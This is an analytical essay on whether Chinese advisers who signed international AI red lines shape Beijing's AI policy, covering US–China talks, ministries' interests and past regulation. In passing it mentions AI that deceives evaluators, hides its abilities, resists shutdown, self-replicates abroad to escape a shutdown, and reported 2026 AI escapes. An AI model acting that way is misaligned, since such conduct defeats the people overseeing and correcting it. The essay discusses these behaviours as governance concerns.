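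Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, Xi asked both countries to coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and to make sure that AI always remained under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). By then he had said much the same thing in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen.

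Bessent described a much more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to conventional operations. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Chinese officials may not have regarded the exchange as an agreement, or may have preferred not to publicise it. Until they confirm it, Bessent's statement is only an American account of what Xi accepted.

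If Bessent is right, the limit is closer to what Fu's talks with Brookings covered, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, than to the work of IDAIS. China could also have drawn on its own earlier position. Zhang Jun told the Security Council in 2023 that countries must prevent "autonomous machine killing".

### What the Foreign Ministry objected to

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI development to slow down for safety. He also wrote that the United States and the rest of the world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, Lim and Kok report. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*).

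Guo's quoted words are about tone and rivalry and do not mention the pace of development, so they are not a clear refusal to slow down. China probably would refuse, since Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. But Amodei had put a request for restraint next to an argument for keeping China behind. Six days before Guo spoke, American agencies had also accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, which China called groundless. A spokesperson could have rejected Amodei's request and argument together without having a view on whether a slower pace would be safer.

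On the day of Guo's rebuke, TC260 published the third version of its framework, which warns about deceptive and self-improving AI. Chinese officials were therefore willing to describe frightening AI behaviour in their own technical documents while accusing an American executive of fearmongering. Their reaction to such warnings seems to depend mostly on who gives them and what that person wants China to do.

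The dialogues' Chinese and Western signatories proposed something different from what Amodei wanted. Their limits would apply to every developer, and systems that failed particular tests would be delayed. In principle, this should appeal more to China, which is slightly behind the frontier, because American companies would probably reach the limits first and have to stop while Chinese companies caught up. But Beijing would have to believe that the Americans had stopped, and let outsiders check that Chinese companies had stopped too. Neither looks likely while Washington is tightening chip restrictions and Bessent is saying American laboratories need to keep their lead.

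### What China accepts and what it refuses

The table sets the dialogues' main requests beside the nearest positions that China has taken with other governments.

| What the dialogues asked for | Closest Chinese position | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down any system that crosses a red line (Oxford) | A "stop button", July 2023 | China's came first and names no trigger |
| Limits on replication, power seeking and deception (Beijing) | AI always under human control | No behaviour ruled out |
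| No substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction (Beijing) | Preventing malicious use | No particular weapons or level of help |
| Incident reporting between countries (Venice) | Channel agreed with the United States, September 2026 | No public definition of an incident |
| An international body of safety authorities (Venice) | An institution within the UN framework; the World AI Cooperation Organization | The UN proposal came first; the new organisation is presented mainly as a way to share AI |
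| Proof of safety from developers (Beijing) | Missing from China's public summary of the September agreement | On the expected American agenda |
| Market access only for countries that meet a global standard (Beijing) | Opposition to exclusive groups | Likely to conflict |

China repeated its objection to exclusive groups just before the Shenzhen summit. The United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, and a reporter asked whether it would affect the meeting. Mao Ning answered that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles, China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). The Foreign Ministry also regards the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue pursued alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental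 dialogue* (2026). The objection to exclusive groups would apply to a red line agreed by a few countries with advanced AI, even if every Chinese scientist approved of its content.

China has said nothing in public about requiring proof of safety, but it has not refused. Bessent, an American official, expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, which is close to what the Beijing signatories demanded. Before the September summit, however, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy exactly as it was, that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. This makes it hard for Bessent to press for such checks, because Chinese negotiators who would rather not discuss testing can quote his own president.

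### Tracing the dialogues' part in the talks

Incident reporting is where the dialogues are most likely to have influenced policy. The Venice signatories, including Xue and Fu, asked for it two years before the governments agreed to it. But the United States proposed the reporting channel, and China accepted. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for similar alerts the same week. Xue wrote in October that he expected the first round to give priority to notification, but the governments had already announced the channel by then, so his remark does not show that he helped to bring it about.

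Advisers may still have made the 2026 dialogue easier for China to accept, as they may have done with the nuclear statement. Yuyuan Tantian's sources included people close to the negotiators and unnamed core participants in unofficial talks between China and the United States. This is the closest thing to a visible link between unofficial talks and the 2026 dialogue, but the link is a journalist who drew on both groups. It is unclear from the account which series of talks the participants belonged to or whether the negotiators had heard their views.

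The source of the idea of grading risks is even harder to identify. Sun, who works at Fu's centre, had asked for incidents to be classified shortly before Yuyuan Tantian put risk grading at the top of its list, so the idea could have come from the centre. It could as easily have come from TC260, which had begun work on a five-level scale a year earlier. Nothing China has said to other governments on these occasions can be traced to the influence of the dialogues.

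A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be a better test of the scientists' influence. Amodei suggested one to the Security Council as a small first agreement that every country could accept, and Xue's October essay lists biological weapons among the dangers on which countries should cooperate. If Beijing and Washington adopt such a ban, its wording may show where it came from. A promise not to build the weapons with AI would not suggest the scientists' influence, but a rule that no AI system may "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design them would point to the Beijing statement.

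## What stops advisers' language from becoming policy

Xue, Yao, Zhang and Fu have signed red lines abroad and warned about AI at home, but no Chinese ministry appears to have made any of the five Beijing red lines binding. One reason is that the advisers' clearest formal link is to the science ministry, which has little say over what companies may release. More powerful ministries have other concerns, as Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, showed in a September 2026 essay.

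### Who has power over AI

Lee (2026) contrasts American and Chinese arguments about AI in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Americans disagree about how far to put safety before speed. Lee thinks the main tension in China is between speed and control, meaning the Communist Party's command of information, data and social order.

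Lee places the main government bodies on one side or the other, with a smaller community that worries about frontier risks. The table combines this grouping with findings on who writes the rules from Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023).

| Body | Main interest in AI | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Control of content and data | Drafts the binding rules and oversees filings and security assessments |
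| Ministry of State Security | Political security and espionage | Works against foreign spies and domestic dissidents |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Growth | Helps carry out the AI Plus programme |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Growth | Helps carry out AI Plus, co-signs rules and supervises CAICT |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and ethics | Appoints expert committees and helps write ethics rules |

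Lee admits that the division is rough. The industry ministry, for example, helped issue the rules on labelling AI content, so it also has a part in control.

Sheehan found that the CAC raises an issue with the Party's leaders, drafts the regulation and then brings in other ministries as co-signatories. Xue's committee advises the science ministry, which signed neither of China's first two binding AI regulations, the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on synthetic media.

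But the science ministry can sometimes get its ideas adopted at a higher level. In July 2021 it published a draft on the ethics of science and technology, and in March 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a version of it. That version mostly covers ethics procedures that scientists and developers should run themselves, which are much easier to accept than a ban on releasing a model.

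The CAC also borrows experts from bodies attached to other ministries, and Sheehan named Xue and his Tsinghua institute among the notable contributors to the debate. Sheehan expected the science ministry to matter more as regulators turned from online content to the models themselves. In an interview soon after the 2024 plenum, an expert told China Media Project that the leadership no longer thought it could leave AI governance to the CAC. If so, the advisers may find more people willing to listen, but they will have to persuade more ministries.

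### Chen Yixin's six risks

The Ministry of State Security does not normally write AI rules, but few ministries are in a better position to make an AI danger seem urgent. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, calls it a critical actor in carrying out Xi's security policy. Chen's essay appeared in the CAC's own journal, and Caixin reported it on 13 September 2026. He listed six risks, which the financial news site JRJ reproduced:

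1. Political security. Hostile forces use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
2. Cyberattacks. New models, among them the American Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, make it easier to find weaknesses and carry out complex attacks.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, while careless Chinese users put sensitive data into foreign products.
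4. Unequal development. Some countries use export controls, closed models and their hold over standards to keep others back.
5. Social governance. Algorithmic bias, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions have outpaced the law.
6. War. AI is becoming central to intelligence, targeting and command.

Chen's list does not include loss of control. He is mostly concerned with how hostile people and governments use AI, and his fourth item is a complaint about foreign trade policy. According to Lee, Chen also warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could set off unrest.

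His second item comes closest to a Beijing red line. The signatories said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself, whereas Chen described fully automated attack and defence as a stage that had already begun. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that his remedies include stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, specific laws on AI, and more research into chips and software. He did not propose banning the capability. A minister who expects foreign AI to attack Chinese networks has good reason to want Chinese AI that can attack foreign ones.

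The omission has limited significance, because a security minister's job is to deal with enemies and Chen had covered much of this ground before. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* describes an earlier article by Chen in the same journal about cyberattacks, leaks and "cognitive warfare". The day after the 2026 essay came out, the national standards committee published a warning about models that deceive their evaluators. So some officials do take loss of control seriously, but the minister of state security did not name it among the main AI risks.

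### Targets for growth and adoption

On the "speed" side, officials have numerical targets. Under AI Plus, the State Council wants the use of AI agents and new intelligent devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Lee adds that local officials have their own reasons to build data centres and show that people are using AI. Officials can show their superiors how far adoption has risen, but not how many accidents a red line has prevented, because nobody can count those.

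Even Chen put development first. He called innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", according to Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Sheehan had similarly written in August 2024 that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to technological progress and geopolitical competition.

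The Beijing red lines would not affect most of AI Plus. Farms, hospitals and factories have no use for a model that copies itself without permission or lies to regulators. A well-publicised disaster could also put people off AI altogether, so an adviser could reasonably tell an economic planner that red lines would protect the 90 per cent target.

That argument is much less likely to persuade frontier companies. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of recent Chinese statements, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu hopes to make its next model "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The Beijing signatories would permit self-improvement only with human approval and assistance. Zhipu's managers could approve each round of training, but "fully" suggests that they hope to do without human assistance. The company, now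 called Z.AI, also published its risk framework with red lines in November.

Lee points out that Chinese developers have a more immediate worry, since a political slip by a chatbot can endanger their business. The armed forces are no more likely to ask for restraint, and Lee finds little evidence in public Chinese military doctrine that anyone wants it.

### Where advisers have room to argue

An adviser who wants to limit the most capable models has to propose something that doesn't conflict with what Xi has already said. In Sheehan's account, few Chinese experts contradict official ideology, and officials will not consider a policy that goes against Xi's stated wishes. But as of 2023, Xi had not dictated the details of AI rules as he had in some other fields. The technology was new and ministries had not spent decades defending their positions on it, which left unusual room for public debate.

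In July 2026 Xi said that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily, which gave advisers a phrase they could fit their warnings into. Two days later Xinhua explained that making AI controllable did not mean putting it in shackles. In September Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar in Beijing, ended an article on AI law in *Guangming Daily* with the same comparison to a horse.

Zou first made some useful criticisms. He warned that tools for defeating hidden labels on AI-generated content keep improving, and that courts have not worked out how to judge a system's autonomy when they assign blame. He praised the new laws and court guidance, and presented the problems as reasons to keep adjusting the rules.

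Advisers can easily describe a test for self-replication as a way to help AI develop steadily. Stopping a leading developer from training its next model is much harder to present that way, especially if an American company is about to release a rival. Advisers may therefore make the milder requests first, or leave the harder ones out.

The official line can also move closer to the advisers' views. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese scientists who want to talk about extinction can now quote a Party journal, although it did not call for a slowdown and some readers may take the passage as its editors' own view.

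Once scientists can cite *Qiushi*, they have less reason to mention a meeting with foreigners in Venice, even if they formed their views there. This helps the advisers but makes it harder for outsiders to trace where those views came from.

### When safety means political control

An official can agree with a red-line adviser about *anquan* and mean something else by it. Suppose an adviser asks for an AI *anquan* system with monitoring and early warning, meaning tests for models that deceive their designers. Chen's proposed platform would also monitor AI *anquan* and give early warning. If its staff spent all their time looking for political rumours, the government could still say it had taken the advice.

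"Human control" has the same weakness. Lee asks whose control Xi means, and an earlier dispute suggests one answer. In 2016 Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, told a business magazine that his news app, Toutiao, needed no editor-in-chief because an algorithm matched stories to readers (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). *People's Daily* replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

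The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, until algorithms took over that person's role. The 2021 regulation put people back in charge by requiring companies to intervene manually in lists of trending topics, so that the lists matched "mainstream value orientations". China enforces this form of human control over AI, but it does not address systems that resist being shut down.

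China Media Project argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. That seems right for ministers' speeches, but technical writing can be much clearer. The national risk framework describes specific behaviours, such as hiding abilities from evaluators, that are plainly distinct from censorship. The industry alliance AIIA also founded a committee in 2023 with *anquan* in its name, a term Sheehan thinks covers both safety and security here.

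China might be able to use its censorship rules for AI safety too. Since 2022, developers have had to file details of certain algorithms in a national registry and carry out their own security assessments. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, and a regulator could add questions about replication or weapons to the existing forms. But the registry initially covered only algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, so a laboratory might not have to register a dangerous model that it kept for internal use.

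### Whether the advisers speak for Beijing

The advisers can also carry ideas the other way, from Beijing to foreigners. Fu's defence of open-source models matched Chinese commercial interests, and CnAISDA, which according to the Carnegie Endowment faces "substantial domestic challenges", has been more active abroad than at home. Other scholars do this openly. *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (Chen, 2026) appeared in *People's Daily*, and Chen's research centre at Fudan University published an English version two days later.

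Sceptics suspect that talk of catastrophic risk is mainly useful to China as diplomacy. Lim writes that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards, and respected scientists who share Western worries can help it get one. Those worries have less support within China. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, says that many in China see AI doomsday warnings as remote and distinctly Western. Kuo suggests that Beijing could deal with a rogue system simply by unplugging it, blacking out the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

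An official who thinks the state can always shut down a dangerous AI model will see little need for red lines. But a shutdown would fail if the model had already copied itself to servers in other countries, where Chinese police cannot go. That is a good reason to care about the red line on replication, and an adviser could explain it to a security minister without relying on Silicon Valley's arguments.

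There is also a good case that the concern is sincere. Sheehan (2023) found that the academics and analysts who shape Chinese AI rules were "genuinely grappling" with AI's effects on people's lives, much like their foreign counterparts. logogram followed several Chinese scientists' comments over the years and saw their thinking develop, although some details remained vague. People only reciting a diplomatic script would have had no reason to develop it in public or to be vague about it. Yao and Xue have also given their warnings to Chinese audiences, which gains them nothing with foreigners.

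It is harder to judge whether officials share the concern. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that China invests in clean energy partly because its policymakers believe climate change is real and serious, and not only because it depends on imported oil and gas. Chan reasons that this dependence can't explain why China is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. Chan thinks policymakers came to believe in the seriousness of climate change in the late 2000s, and that AI safety will likewise need to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

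The coal test is hard for AI policy to pass. There is no public example of Chinese officials delaying a model or giving up a capability because they feared losing control of it, and monitoring platforms and frameworks cost much less than closing coal mines. On this evidence, the advisers' concern is more credible than the state's. The advisers may well be both sincere and useful to Beijing, since a government would naturally send someone to a safety meeting who believes in its purpose.

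### What secret advice can hide

The records of even the best-documented cases of expert influence in China have gaps. In early 2019 the CAC asked AIIA to set up a technical committee on AI and online content, which CAICT led with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its members held workshops with companies and academics, and drafted pledges, standards and certification schemes for recommendation algorithms. Sheehan could reconstruct the committee's first year largely because somebody had uploaded slides to the alliance's website in 2020.

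Without those slides, outsiders might have concluded that the committee had done very little. Even with them, Sheehan could say only that the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. With so little known about a committee on news apps, outsiders are unlikely to find a record of what Xue told a minister about self-improving AI.

Even if advice is private, companies have to know about a regulation to obey it, so secrecy can't explain the absence of a binding rule. The 2019 committee's work became public within about a year as a certification scheme, and a binding regulation on the same subject followed in 2021. No comparable rule has appeared in the more than two and a half years since scientists presented the Beijing red lines to Chinese officials. That is reasonable evidence against a large hidden influence on binding rules, but we can infer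 almost nothing from it about whether the advisers have made a few senior people more worried.

### How labour scholars changed an algorithm rule

Chinese scholars can affect regulation, even on subjects the Party did not raise first. The CAC began work on recommendation algorithms because it wanted to control the news. In 2020 a magazine article drew on research by Chinese labour sociologists to describe how algorithms set routes and delivery times that endangered food-delivery riders. The article spread widely online, and many readers were furious with the delivery companies.

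The CAC published its draft regulation in August 2021. The final version, in force from March 2022, requires companies to protect fair pay and adequate rest for workers scheduled by an algorithm. These provisions have no obvious connection with political control of the news, and Sheehan traces them to the outcry and the scholarship behind it.

The evidence is good but imperfect. The order of events fits, the provision addresses the problem the sociologists had described, and the route through a magazine was public. But the government was also cracking down on large technology companies in 2021, and Sheehan notes that officials added rules against unfair pricing and anti-competitive conduct at the time. The crackdown could have contributed to the labour provisions too. The sociologists also share the credit with journalists and millions of angry readers.

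Companies also had some success, and their influence is easier to see in the wording of regulation. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and the CAC used it in the title of its 2022 regulation. Because the term had entered the Chinese debate only in 2020, Sheehan could trace it from Tencent to the regulation. Chinese regulators have not taken up any phrase from the dialogues in this way.

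An idea's foreign origin would not have disqualified it either. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and Chinese policy writers studied New York City's rules on algorithmic transparency.

### What the red-line advisers lack

The labour scholars benefited because the CAC was already writing a regulation for its own reasons, and officials only had to add a provision. The red-line advisers would need the CAC either to start a new regulation on dangerous capabilities or to see its existing rules as a suitable place to address them.

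The scholars could also point to victims whom the public could easily picture, since most Chinese city-dwellers have met a delivery rider. The advisers have no comparable victims of models that conceal their abilities. Lawfare lists weaker opposition to AI among China's competitive advantages over the United States. That weaker opposition leaves advisers with less public anger to draw on when they ask for restraint.

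The groups' requests also differed in how well they suited the government. Fair pay and rest cost the delivery companies money, but the government was happy at the time for them to bear that cost. The scholars who commented on the 2023 generative AI draft wanted looser rules, as the companies did, and the government hoped for a strong AI industry. A binding red line could stop a leading Chinese developer while it was competing with American ones, and few officials outside the science ministry would gain from that.

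Those scholars also had a draft to work on. The closest equivalent for loss of control is a guide to guardrails proposed in the 2025 standards plan, and the advisers have no official text to correct until a draft of it comes out.

An accident could change much of this quickly. In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a video that put one actress's face on another's body. Two months later, after requests from several ministries, a legislative subcommittee announced an amendment to the civil code to ban the practice. The AI escapes in summer 2026 involved an American company's servers and a British test environment, but if the next one shuts down a Chinese hospital, the CAC may want a rule within weeks, and the advisers will have a list of red lines ready to offer.
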